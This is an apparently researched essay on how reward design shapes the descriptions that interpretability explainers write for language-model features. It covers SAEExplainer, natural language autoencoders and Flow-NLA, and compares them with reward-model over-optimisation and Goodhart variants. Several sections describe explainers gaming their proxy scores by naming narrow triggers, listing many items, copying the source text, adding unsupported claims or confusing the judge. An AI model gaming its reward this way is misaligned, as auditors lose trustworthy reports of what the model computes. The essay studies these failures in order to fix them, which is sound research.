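Here w is the winner, l is the loser, π is the explainer's current probability of writing a description, and π₀ is that probability before this round of training. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

At the start π equals π₀, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the bracket rises to log 4, about 1.39. The first round uses a β of 0.1, so the loss falls to 0.63. As in the earlier penalty formula, a larger β keeps the explainer closer to its starting point.

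The loss depends on which description won, but not by how much. A description that beat its rival by 15% counts as much as one whose rival didn't activate the feature at all.

In the second round, the improved explainer writes new candidates, usually for the same features, and the researchers score and pair them as before. The explainer from the first round now supplies π₀.

### From naval ships to the Royal Navy

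For one feature of Llama 3.1 8B, the explainer wrote "references to naval ships and their specifications" before any preference training. After the first round, it wrote "references to shipbuilding and naval history, particularly related to ship classes and their fates". After the second, it described shipbuilding and commissioning, including cancellations and fates, "particularly for ships of the Royal Navy".

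The researchers then gave each version a generation score, which counts how many of ten sentences raised the feature above half its recorded maximum. The original description scored zero, the version after one round of training scored eight, and the version after two rounds scored ten.

Narrowing a description helps only if the narrower version matches what activates the feature. For another feature, the explainer started with "HTML tags and their attributes" and switched in the first round to the opening tag for a table footnote. Both descriptions scored zero. In the second round it settled on the tags for superscript text, and all ten sentences activated the feature.

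*SAEExplainer* also compares descriptions across 2,000 features that the explainer hadn't seen in training. The researchers took the 10% of feature pairs whose directions were least alike and measured what share had descriptions among the most similar 10% of all pairs. The share was 15.92% for Neuronpedia's default descriptions and 3.74% for the trained explainer's.

If descriptions were unrelated to directions, the rate would be 10%, so Neuronpedia's descriptions did worse than chance. For example, Neuronpedia labels two features whose directions are far apart "Technical terms related to web development and design" and "Technical terms related to databases and software development". The trained explainer mentions HTML and CSS styling for the first and code for seeding and migrating databases for the second.

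This comparison has three weaknesses as evidence of drift. It doesn't include the explainer before preference training. Descriptions that the general-purpose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for Neuronpedia got 6.66%, so using a stronger model could alone produce about three-quarters of the drop. The trained explainer also has an advantage because it works from the feature's direction, which the researchers used to decide which features were alike.

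The rate can also miss a general drift towards generic descriptions. The most similar 10% always contains 10% of the pairs, so the rate wouldn't change if every pair of descriptions became more alike by the same amount. The average similarity between descriptions in the far-apart pairs is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on a ranking. It was 0.475 for Neuronpedia and 0.383 for the trained explainer.

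Neither figure covers neighbouring features, which a generic description is most likely to confuse. The paper gives only one example, a pair of features with similar directions. Neuronpedia described one as "Phrases indicating possession or ownership" and the other as forms of the word "have". The trained explainer identified the verb "has" for the first and "have" and "had" for the second, but described both as about possession or existence.

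### Why this score favours narrow descriptions

In the river example, suppose the feature activates at 10 on any African river and 0 on everything else. Given "names of rivers", the writing model mentions an African river in one text in five. The chance that at least one of four texts does is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, so this description scores 5.9 on average. "Names of African rivers" scores 10 every time. Under detection with random negatives, the generic description scored slightly higher.

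Training can keep pushing the explainer towards narrower descriptions after its description is right. Suppose the activation is 10 on the Nile and 7 on other African rivers. "The Nile" always scores 10, while "names of African rivers" scores 10 only if at least one of its four texts mentions the Nile. If each text has a one-in-three chance of mentioning it, then about 20% of the time none of them will, and the description will score 7.

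When "names of African rivers" scores 30% lower than "the Nile", the gap is large enough to make it the loser of a pair. The rest of the time the two tie, so they don't form a pair. The explainer therefore learns to prefer "the Nile" whenever the two are paired, even though "the Nile" omits most of the rivers that activate the feature.

The score doesn't penalise a description for leaving out texts that activate the feature. The final Royal Navy description may be too narrow for this reason. The feature could be equally active on American and Japanese warships, and ten successful sentences about British ships wouldn't reveal that.

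The researchers saw a possible sign that descriptions were becoming too narrow when they tried 2, 6 and 10 candidates per feature on Gemma 2 9B. With more candidates, a larger share of the sentences written from the descriptions activated the feature. But the intervention score fell, so the descriptions became less useful for recognising texts the model wrote with the feature turned up.

They suggest that choosing from more candidates favours descriptions with stronger peaks and a narrower meaning, which they see as a trade-off between maximum activation and "broad semantic fidelity". If so, selection would work against generic descriptions, and more strongly as the number of candidates grows. However, they inferred the narrowing from the intervention score and didn't measure it directly.

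Taking the maximum score over several texts can also reward long lists. Suppose four topics are equally likely to be the one that activates a feature. If the explainer names one, it has a 25% chance of the full score. If it names all four and the writing model produces a text about each, one text will activate the feature, so the description gets the full score despite three wrong items. Averaging the four texts' scores would remove this advantage, because both strategies would get a quarter of the full score on average.

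Lists of mostly wrong items can't account for all of the improvement, because the ten-sentence test counts how many sentences activate the feature. For one layer of Llama, 58.4% of the sentences written from the trained explainer's descriptions did, compared with 33.9% of those written from Neuronpedia's.

A list of correct items can also raise the score by leading the writing model to put several triggers in one text. The trained explainer's description of the Dart feature mentions the language's core library, a file from the Flutter toolkit, and the terms "Zone", "async" and "Future". The writing model's sentence contains all of these and reached an activation of 135.54, compared with a maximum of 80.589 recorded on Neuronpedia. A sentence for the "Hates" feature included three film titles with that word and reached 12.44, compared with a recorded maximum of 2.969.

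*SAEExplainer* takes these results as confirmation that the method goes beyond the limits of its training data. But they may only show that the sentences contain more triggers than ordinary text. A description can produce extreme activations and still poorly describe the texts on which the feature is moderately active.

Several of the paper's evaluation metrics resemble the reward, because in both a language model writes texts from the description and the researchers measure the feature's activation. They used different prompts for training and evaluation, which makes it harder for the explainer to succeed by fitting a particular prompt. But a description that is good at producing peaks should still do well on all of these metrics.

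Some of the metrics also compare activating sentences with sentences meant to leave the feature inactive. The prompt specifies that the inactive sentences should be "completely unrelated" to the description, so the comparison can't test whether the description distinguishes the feature from its neighbours.

A small test with people is more convincing. For each of 50 features, three annotators read a description and two texts with similar meanings, one that strongly activated the feature and one that didn't activate it at all. They chose the text they thought would activate it. Guessing would give 25 correct answers out of 50, and the annotators averaged 31 with Neuronpedia's default descriptions, 40.67 with Claude's and 43.67 with the trained explainer's.

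This test differs from the reward and measures the ability that generic descriptions lack. It also catches some descriptions that are too narrow, but only if they fail to cover a text that strongly activates the feature. Detection tests would show how much coverage the explainer lost if they used texts from the whole range of activations and reported true and false positive rates separately for each training stage.

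### A reward for rebuilding the activation

The natural language autoencoders (NLAs) from the previous section are trained on a score that involves no test texts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced them in 2026, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes how they work.

Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the model under study. The explainer receives an activation h in a place where the model would normally receive a word, and writes four or five short fragments describing it. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that produced h, reads the fragments and outputs an estimate ĥ. The explainer's reward is minus the squared distance between the two:

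reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

The explainer learns from this reward by reinforcement learning. The reconstructor trains alongside it, using ordinary regression to bring ĥ closer to h.

The reward doesn't require readable English, so both models first train on activations paired with Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. A KL penalty then keeps the explainer close to the style it learned from these summaries. Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation. Anthropic's NLAs for three Claude models reach about 0.6 to 0.8.

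Unlike detection, this reward usually makes generic descriptions costly. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, show this for activations scaled to length 1. Let μ be the average of the activations for which the explainer writes a particular description. The best possible reconstructor then has an expected error of:

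2 − 2‖μ‖

If the explainer writes a description for only one activation, μ has length 1 and the error is 0. If it writes the same description equally often for two activations at right angles to each other, μ has length 0.71 and the error is 0.59. With four activations, all at right angles to each other, the length is 0.5 and the error is 1. The explainer therefore gets less reward when it reuses a description for different activations, even though the reward doesn't involve comparing them directly.

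But μ depends on when the explainer writes a description, not on when it is true. If the explainer names the same university for most campus announcements, that name helps the reconstructor recognise a campus announcement even when the university is wrong. The reward can therefore favour specific details whether or not they are correct.

### Right activation, wrong details

Denamganaï tested how much this reward depends on individual claims, using a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and activations from 40 conversations between people and chatbots. He used the reconstructor as the judge. It turned each candidate description into an activation, and the winner was the candidate whose activation was closer to the real one. This set-up favours the NLA, because the reconstructor was trained with the explainer and the comparison uses the real activation, which a human reader wouldn't have.

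The correct description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of activations from other conversations. Denamganaï then had another language model change one claim in each description and keep nearly all of the wording. In one case, the model changed "trademark" to "copyright" and left the other eight claims alone. Against these altered versions, the original won only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7%, 35 conversations). The 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. Changing two or four claims instead of one made little difference.

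On average, a single false claim increased the angle between the reconstructed and real activations by only 0.06 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees, and a description of a different activation increased it by 23.86 degrees. An explainer trained on reconstruction would therefore lose roughly 30 times as much reward for harmless rewording as for a false claim.

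The experiment covers only one NLA and only claims about the conversation, not claims about what the model was planning or computing. Denamganaï also assumes that the explainer's original description is true, which is doubtful. Lek and colleagues used an automated judge to check a released NLA for the same Qwen model, and it rated 92.6% of the claims as unsupported by the source text. If the original claim was already false, neither it nor its false replacement would be much more likely to produce the better reconstruction. This could account for part of the 60.2% result.

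A related test doesn't depend on that assumption. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time, whether or not they were true, and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. It got noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. The overall score held up under paraphrasing but dropped sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, so the reconstructor seems to rely mainly on the gist.

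The 2% figure is a lower bound because the method misses many claims that matter. In a control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The explainer and reconstructor can also come to use words differently from how people do, although so far the clear examples come from small artificial set-ups.

### More useful, but less reliable

The original NLA study predicted that training would reduce the number of false claims, because removing a true claim hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one. The number didn't fall, as one might expect if reconstruction hardly depends on individual claims.

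Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models and found that unsupported claims increased during training. They had a language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, check the descriptions at different stages. The share of claims that the text didn't support, and the share of the description those claims took up, rose by up to 11 percentage points. In the finished NLAs, between 78% and 84% of claims were unsupported. Most of this problem must therefore have been present after the initial training on summaries, before reconstruction became the reward.

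One source text gives Di'Jonn Grizzell as the real name behind the stage name "Jonn Hart". The NLA correctly reported that the text was giving somebody's real name, but the specific names it suggested, "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell", were wrong.

The descriptions also became more useful. In one test, a judge answered a question about a text using either that text's description or the description of a closely related text with a different answer. For example, the texts might be "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", with the question asking who lent the book. A description that mentioned only a loan would fit both texts equally well. Before reinforcement learning, the matching description made the correct answer about two to three times as likely as the other description did. After a few hundred updates, it made the correct answer 3 to 11 times as likely.

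Reconstruction also improved as unsupported claims and writing defects became more common, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. But any two quantities that rise steadily during training will be correlated, so changing the reward is a better test of whether the reward caused these problems.

For this test, Lek and colleagues developed Flow-NLA. Its reconstructor receives the explainer's description and a noisy copy of the activation, and has to remove the noise. The explainer gets a higher reward when its description helps the reconstructor do this across a range of noise levels.

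A description can raise the new reward even when it doesn't reduce the ordinary reconstruction error. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and a description fits only east and west. The description rules out half of the possibilities, but the average of east and west is zero, the same as the average of all four directions, so the ordinary error stays at 2. If the reconstructor is also given a noisy copy of the activation that points north-east, the description makes east the probable answer. The expected gain in reward is about log 2, or one bit.

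Training with this reward produced fewer unsupported claims, and the descriptions stayed about as useful on average:

| Model | Unsupported claims with ordinary reconstruction | Unsupported claims with Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

It isn't clear why this worked, because Flow-NLA doesn't check claims against the text either. Lek and colleagues also warn that other differences between the experiments limit how much they can attribute to the reward, and one automated judge gave all the ratings. But the result suggests that even two versions of a reconstruction reward can lead explainers to behave differently.

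### Better reconstruction, worse auditing

Descriptions can also lose information that people want from them as reconstruction improves. Bazzani and Mossing tracked several tests of that information during 500 iterations of reinforcement learning on reconstruction, averaging the results over 12 runs (four versions of the NLA with three random seeds each). Every score rose sharply over the first 100 iterations. Two then declined while reconstruction kept improving.

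One of the declining scores measured whether a judge could use the descriptions to tell which of three periods between 1700 and 1920 a passage of prose came from. The other measured whether the description of an activation just before Qwen answered a maths problem mentioned a plausible method, such as Vieta's formula. Scores for revealing a secret word or detecting an artificially added concept kept improving for most of the run, and two others stayed roughly flat.

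Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details that help reconstruction may replace information that is more useful to an auditor. This is plausible because each NLA description can have at most 150 tokens. For instance, knowing when a passage was written may be less useful for rebuilding an activation than knowing the exact words the model has just read. They didn't test this explanation directly.

At the extreme, an explainer could earn a high reward by copying the text that produced the activation, without explaining anything. One experimental version, which received activations from 12 consecutive tokens, copied an average of 11.2 tokens in a row, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA. A reconstructor that received the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description explained 64% of the variance. The full NLA explained about 80%, so copying alone could earn much of the reward. So far,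 though, the experimental version's auditing scores haven't clearly suffered.

The table compares these results with detection and with the accuracy reward that made NLA descriptions vaguer. An error is unpenalised if it reduces the explainer's reward little or not at all. The experiments used different models and measures, so the table gives only the direction of each drift.

| Score | What it rewards | What it leaves unpriced | Observed drift |
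|---|---|---|---|
| Detection with random negatives | Covering the activating texts without matching many random ones | Matching a rare neighbour's texts | No direct test yet; McCann predicts generic descriptions |
| Highest activation in generated texts (*SAEExplainer*) | Naming a strong trigger | Missed activating texts; wrong items in a list | Narrower descriptions |
| Reconstruction (standard NLA) | Details that help rebuild the activation | Most individual false claims | More specific and useful, but with more unsupported claims; some auditing scores fall |
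| Noise removal (Flow-NLA) | Narrowing down the possible activations | Lack of support in the text | Similar gains in usefulness, with less growth in unsupported claims |
| Reconstruction plus judged accuracy throughout training (Bazzani and Mossing) | Rebuilding the activation while avoiding false claims | Leaving out true details that add little to reconstruction | Vaguer, more hedged descriptions |

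## How does this compare with over-optimising other proxies?

Detection scores with random negatives barely penalise a description's mistakes on neighbours' texts. People who optimise other proxies have found similar gaps. Some only make an improvement look bigger than it is, while others make the real result worse.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimising a metric can break its connection to the goal.

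In the *regressional* variant, the metric is the goal plus random error, so picking the highest metric also picks lucky errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. An explainer's best-scoring candidate out of ten is likewise partly good and partly lucky. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out how much of the gain is real when quality and error are independent and normally distributed:

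expected real gain = measured gain × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

If real quality and the judge's error both have a standard deviation of 0.05, a description that scores 0.10 above average is about 0.05 better on average. That is disappointing but not harmful, because real quality still rises with the score. A LessWrong post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, questions whether this belongs under Goodhart's law, since any imperfect measure has some unavoidable error.

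In the *extremal* variant, the metric tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extremes that optimisation reaches. The sentence generated for the Dart feature in *SAEExplainer* may be an example. In ordinary text, a stronger activation is a fair sign that the text fits the feature. But this sentence reached a record activation, and at that level a higher peak may only mean that the text contains more triggers.

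In the *causal* variant, the people who rely on the metric do something that breaks its link to the goal. For example, if a team replaced the close negatives in its tests with random ones, generic descriptions would score higher without being any better.

The *adversarial* variant involves another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant include "cobra effects", named after a supposed bounty on cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. Under their definition, rewarding an agent according to the metric is enough, so any explainer trained on its detection score could count. Gao and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for a model that actively manipulates the metric. McCann's argument doesn't require the explainer to manipulate the metric.

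Drift towards generic descriptions best fits a case that Manheim and Garrabrant discuss only briefly, in which the goal has several causes and the metric measures only some of them. The goal can be written as G = C + S, where C is what the detection score measures and S is how well the description separates the feature from its neighbours. If S varies independently of C, it acts as extra noise, and the failure is regressional. But if each unit gained in C lowers S by k units, G changes by 1 − k, so optimisation lowers G whenever k is above 1.

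In the river example, k is about 12, because dropping "African" gains 0.0355 when 1% of the negatives mention other rivers but loses 0.41 when all of them do. This calculation weights the two tests equally, but other weightings are possible. Someone who never needs to tell the feature from its neighbours would lose nothing by giving S no weight.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation of the measure is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. The paper proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, and that long tails favour harm. Accuracies lie between 0 and 1, so an explainer can't produce the enormous discrepancies that a long tail allows. The explainer can still do limited harm because C trades off against S.

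### When the proxy omits something people value

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a much stronger result about omissions. In their model, a person values L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for a limited resource, and each has a minimum level. A robot maximises a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes.

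If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits will be at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower one of those attributes slightly, use the freed resource to raise an attribute the proxy counts, and get a higher proxy value.

Their example is a recommender system whose designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the four values start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. As the system shifts resources towards these two, the total rises until all four are at 5, for a total of 20. But the proxy keeps improving until revenue and engagement are each at 7.07 and the other two are at zero, by which point the total has fallen to 14.1.

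The loss is modest here because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. For the proxy to drive total value below any given level, an omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. This also requires, roughly, that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every value, the set of feasible states with at least that value must be compact.) Under these conditions, the result holds for every optimisation method and every incomplete proxy of this kind.

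Specificity resembles an omitted attribute but only partly meets these assumptions. Detection doesn't omit it entirely, since a few random negatives may come from neighbours. Specificity also doesn't always compete with the rest of the score, because dropping "African" wouldn't raise the score if the judge were perfect.

The floor isn't very low either, since a description that can't separate two features still scores 0.5, and random negatives should stop the drift well before descriptions become empty. The theorem therefore explains why an explainer might drop distinctions the test hardly checks, but it doesn't support predicting unlimited loss.

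Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that optimisation helps again if the robot has to keep the omitted attributes constant, or if the person keeps revising the proxy. With revision, the proxy should include whatever the person would currently gain most from improving, and the robot mustn't move too far between revisions or waste resources. A fixed detection test isn't revised this way, so its negatives stay random even after the explainer has learned to reject nearly all of them.

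### How reward models lose track of quality

The best-measured case of over-optimisation comes from training chatbots. Developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then optimise the chatbot for the reward model's score. Beyond some point, the score keeps rising while people's opinion of the answers gets worse.

Measuring over-optimisation with human judges is expensive, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. They used it to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimised a GPT-3 model against each proxy and tracked its score from the gold model.

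They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. Two curves fitted well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score, and α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the penalty from the earlier sections). Optimisation should stop where R peaks, which is where its derivative is zero. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/2β, with a gain of α²/4β, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1).

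Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so their curves turned down later. The researchers attribute the downturn mainly to extremal failures, in which the optimised answers no longer resemble the proxy's training data, and link the regressional part to α. In their set-up, a KL penalty acted like early stopping and didn't improve the gold score at any given distance.

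Later work has mostly supported the general pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. When performance was measured by GPT-4's preferences, the curve's error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length didn't stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports that true performance falls past a critical point for a wide range of environments and reward functions, so the pattern isn't limited to language models.

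Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of training data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence allowed, then the achievable gain grows roughly as:

√min(log M, K)

Optimising further helps only until K reaches about log M. After that, the data can't support a larger gain, and extra optimisation risks doing harm. More data also has sharply diminishing returns. Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit by only about 25%. In Aouad and colleagues' tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The rule describes the possible gain, but not how far quality falls with too much optimisation.

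A chatbot's reward model makes mistakes partly because it was trained on too few comparisons, so more data improves it. But adding more random negatives doesn't remove the bias towards generic descriptions in an explainer's detection score.

### What the curve might look like for an explainer

Nobody seems to have published such a curve for explainers. The river example suggests what it might look like. Suppose 70% of an explainer's descriptions are wrong at the start, 20% are generic and 10% are specific. Wrong descriptions score 0.5 on every test. The explainer is optimised for detection with 1% of negatives from neighbours, and the gold score comes from a stricter test in which half are. The exponential formula from the drift section gives the best mixture at each distance d:

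| d | Wrong | Generic | Specific | Detection score | Stricter score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 0.55 | 32% | 47% | 21% | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 1.09 | 1% | 75% | 24% | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| 1.24 | 0% | 99% | 1% | 0.98 | 0.75 |

Removing wrong descriptions improves both the detection score and the stricter score at first. Once hardly any are left, the explainer can raise its detection score only by replacing specific descriptions with generic ones, which lowers the stricter score. It soon stops falling, because it can't go below 0.745, the score of a purely generic explainer. In the curves of Gao and colleagues, by contrast, the decline has no limit.

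The final stricter score is still well above the initial one. A researcher who tested the explainer only before and after training would correctly conclude that training had helped, but would miss that stopping earlier would have helped more.

Measuring a real curve with best-of-n would be fairly cheap. For a few hundred features, the explainer would write, say, 1,000 descriptions each. Detection would pick the best of the first 1, 3, 10, 30 and so on, and a different judge would score the winners on neighbours' texts. Gao and colleagues calculate the distance directly from n:

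KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Choi and colleagues generated n = 50 candidates, which gives d = 1.71. That is considerable selection, though less than in a best-of-1,000 experiment, where d is 2.43.

The formula overstates d when candidates repeat, as short descriptions often do. In the river example, d can't exceed 1.27 however many candidates the explainer writes, because the explainer starts with a 20% chance of writing the generic description. Researchers would need to estimate the real divergence from how often each description occurs. With reinforcement learning, they could save the explainer regularly during training and compare the probabilities that the saved and original versions give to the same descriptions.

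Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning requires far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. Plotting the stricter score against the detection score, rather than against KL, would therefore be a better way to compare the two methods.

### Captions that fit more than one picture

Image captioning is a closer parallel, because captioners also tend to write true but generic descriptions. *Discriminability objective for training descriptive captions* (Luo, Price and colleagues, 2018) shows two pictures, one of an airliner taking off from a runway and one of a jet high above the clouds. A leading captioner described both as "a large airplane is flying in the sky".

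The captioner had been optimised for CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's phrases match five captions written by people. CIDEr gives less weight to phrases that are common across the collection, so it discourages stock phrases to some extent. But it doesn't check whether the caption would fit another picture equally well.

Luo and colleagues report something close to the before-and-after test that is missing for explainers. They first trained a captioner to imitate human captions. They then continued training one copy by imitation and switched another to reinforcement learning on CIDEr. To test the captions, five people each saw a caption with two similar pictures and chose the picture it described.

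CIDEr training raised the CIDEr score from 1.22 to 1.26. The share of pairs on which at least four of five people chose correctly fell from 59.1% to 56.0%, and the share on which all five were correct fell from 44.3% to 36.0%. With 1,000 pairs, chance could explain the smaller drop but probably not the larger one. In a smaller test of a simpler captioner, people's accuracy didn't show the same drop, although an automatic matching model did worse at telling the captions apart. This is modest evidence that optimising for similarity to reference captions can make captions more generic.

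Luo and colleagues' remedy was to subtract a penalty from the reward:

reward = CIDEr − λL

The penalty L comes from a separate model that rates how well a caption c fits a picture I, written s(I, c). It has two parts, and the one that compares pictures is:

max over other pictures I′ of [0.2 + s(I′, c) − s(I, c)], or 0 if that is negative

The caption must fit its own picture better than it fits any other picture in the batch, by at least 0.2. The other part compares captions in the same way.

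Taking the maximum makes a large difference when neighbours are rare. If 1% of random pictures were close neighbours, about 72% of 128-picture batches would contain at least one among the other 127 pictures, and that one could determine the whole penalty. Balanced accuracy would average the same mistake with more than a hundred easy cases.

| Captions | At least four of five people correct | Matching model correct | CIDEr |
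|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr only | 56.0% | 68.2% | 1.260 |
| With penalty, λ = 1 | 61.7% | 72.6% | 1.277 |
| With penalty, λ = 10 | 64.6% | 79.8% | 1.143 |
| Human | 82.4% | 74.3% | not reported |

The small penalty made captions more specific and slightly improved CIDEr, so the original captioner could have been more specific without a lower CIDEr score. Luo and colleagues suggest that the penalty helped training escape a poor solution. The larger penalty raised the number of different captions for 5,000 pictures from 2,640 to 4,471, but it made the captions somewhat less fluent, with one beginning "a sunset of a sunset with a sunset".

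The captions produced with the larger penalty also show signs of over-optimisation. The matching model did better with them than with human captions, while people did far worse. A second matching model, trained separately but with the same design, gave almost the same results as the first. A second judge therefore wouldn't have revealed the problem if it was too similar to the first.

Explainers differ from captioners in what counts as a mistake. A captioner can add any detail that is visible in the picture, such as "with bikes", and be correct. An explainer sees only a few dozen examples, so "in Africa" can fit them all and still be wrong about the feature. Penalising explanations that also fit neighbouring features would push explainers to add such details, even though they can't check from the examples alone whether the details belong.

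### Bland replies in conversation

Early neural chatbots similarly overused generic replies. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained one on film subtitles and found that four phrases, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of its replies. Only 0.45% of sentences in the subtitles contained "I don't know".

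The chatbot picked the reply with the highest probability given the message. "I don't know" fits many messages, while the probability of a real answer is split among many possible replies. When asked its age, the chatbot gave "I don't know" a higher probability than "Twenty-five", "Five" or "Eight". A single generic wording has a similar advantage over many specific ones when their scores tie.

Li and colleagues proposed choosing the reply that maximises:

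log p(T|S) − λ log p(T)

The second term lowers the value of replies that are likely whatever the message. Suppose "I don't know" has a probability of 10% after this question and 8% in general, while "Twenty-five" has 4% and 0.1%. With λ = 1, the objective compares the ratios, which are 1.25 and 40, so "Twenty-five" wins easily. An equivalent version, apart from a constant, rewards replies from which a second model could guess the message:

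(1 − λ) log p(T|S) + λ log p(S|T)

The researchers changed only how the chatbot chose its replies, not how it was trained. On a Twitter test, the second version raised BLEU, which measures overlap with human replies, from 4.31 to 5.22, and the proportion of distinct word pairs from 0.107 to 0.270. Human judges also preferred the new replies, though they had been told to favour specific ones.

The first version could produce ungrammatical replies, because it penalised a high p(T), which fluent sentences also have. Li and colleagues reduced this problem by applying the penalty only to the opening words. The second version reordered a long list of candidates generated by the chatbot, so it depended on the list containing something specific. *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (2018) also lists the time needed to train the second model as a drawback.

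Subtracting log p(T) has much the same purpose as Denamganaï's informativeness, since both give less credit to what would fit almost anything. But p(T) measures how often people use a phrase, not how many cases it is true of. "I haven't a clue" is rarer than "I don't know" and no more informative. An explainer could avoid the penalty by wording "names of rivers" unusually. The version that guesses the message is harder to exploit, because an unusual phrase doesn't help anyone recover the input unless it contains more information.

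The causes also differ. Li and colleagues' chatbot learned to imitate conversations without being optimised against a judge. Its blandness shows that a model can tend towards safe, general text before any selection by score.

### Labels for clusters of documents

The choice between generic and specific descriptions has a direct counterpart in information retrieval, the field behind search engines. Programs group similar documents into clusters and give each cluster a short label. Cluster-internal labelling uses only the documents in the cluster, for example by choosing their most typical words. Differential labelling also uses documents outside the cluster and chooses words that distinguish the cluster from them.

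Suppose 100 of 1,000 documents form a cluster about African rivers. "River" appears in 95 of the 100 and in 150 of the other 900. "Africa" appears in 80 of the 100 and in 20 of the others. An internal method that counts words would choose "river". A differential method might use mutual information, the number of bits that a word's presence or absence gives about whether a document is in the cluster. It would choose "Africa", because the mutual information is 0.26 bits for "Africa" and 0.19 for "river".

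Mutual information is also low for labels that are too narrow. "Ruvuma" might appear in five of the cluster's 100 documents and nowhere else. Its mutual information with the cluster would be only 0.02 bits, because the other 95 documents don't contain it.

The program here normally counts words instead of training a model to write, and there is no judge to misapply a label, but the comparison set matters just as much. If only 10 of the other 900 documents (about 1%) mention a river, "river" provides 0.38 bits and again scores higher than "Africa". Even a method designed to find distinguishing labels will choose the generic one if it compares the cluster with the whole collection and close neighbours are rare. "River" would be almost useless for distinguishing the cluster from just those 10 documents, because all of them contain it.

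## Can the score be changed so that specific descriptions win?

In the river example, "names of rivers" scores higher than "names of African rivers" because the test contains almost no texts about rivers outside Africa. The most direct fix is to add some. McCann proposes taking them from the feature's neighbours and calls the method discrimination scoring.

### Testing a description against its neighbours

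To score the description of a feature f, a researcher first finds k neighbours by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of texts that activate both features divided by the number that activate at least one. For each neighbour g, the researcher samples m pairs of texts. One text in each pair (t⁺) activates f but not g, and the other (t⁻) activates g but not f. The judge reads f's description and estimates how likely f is to be active on each text. The score is the share of pairs in which t⁺ gets the higher estimate:

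S = share of pairs with J(t⁺) > J(t⁻), averaged over the k neighbours

Suppose the neighbour is active only on rivers outside Africa, and the judge makes the same mistakes as before but answers only yes or no. Given "names of rivers", it accepts 98% of both kinds of text. It ranks a pair correctly only when it accepts t⁺ and rejects t⁻, so it ranks 2% of pairs correctly (0.98 × 0.02). Given "names of African rivers", it ranks 83% correctly (0.90 × 0.92).

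Most of the other pairs are ties. If a tie earns half a point, as it usually does in an AUC, the scores become 0.50 for the generic description and 0.91 for the specific one. With yes-or-no verdicts and half credit for ties, discrimination scoring is equivalent to detection with neighbours' texts as negatives, so these scores equal the balanced accuracies for a detection test in which every negative is about another river.

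McCann expects a generic description to score about 0.5, but his formula gives no credit for ties. An explainer optimised against this score could therefore be rewarded for confusing the judge. If a description were so confusing that the judge answered at random, the judge would rank 25% of pairs correctly, compared with 2% for the true description "names of rivers".

A judge that returns probabilities would produce few ties, but even the smallest difference would count as a full win. "Rivers, for example the Nile" might slightly raise the judge's probability for every African river. The description could then win most pairs even though it still applies to rivers everywhere.

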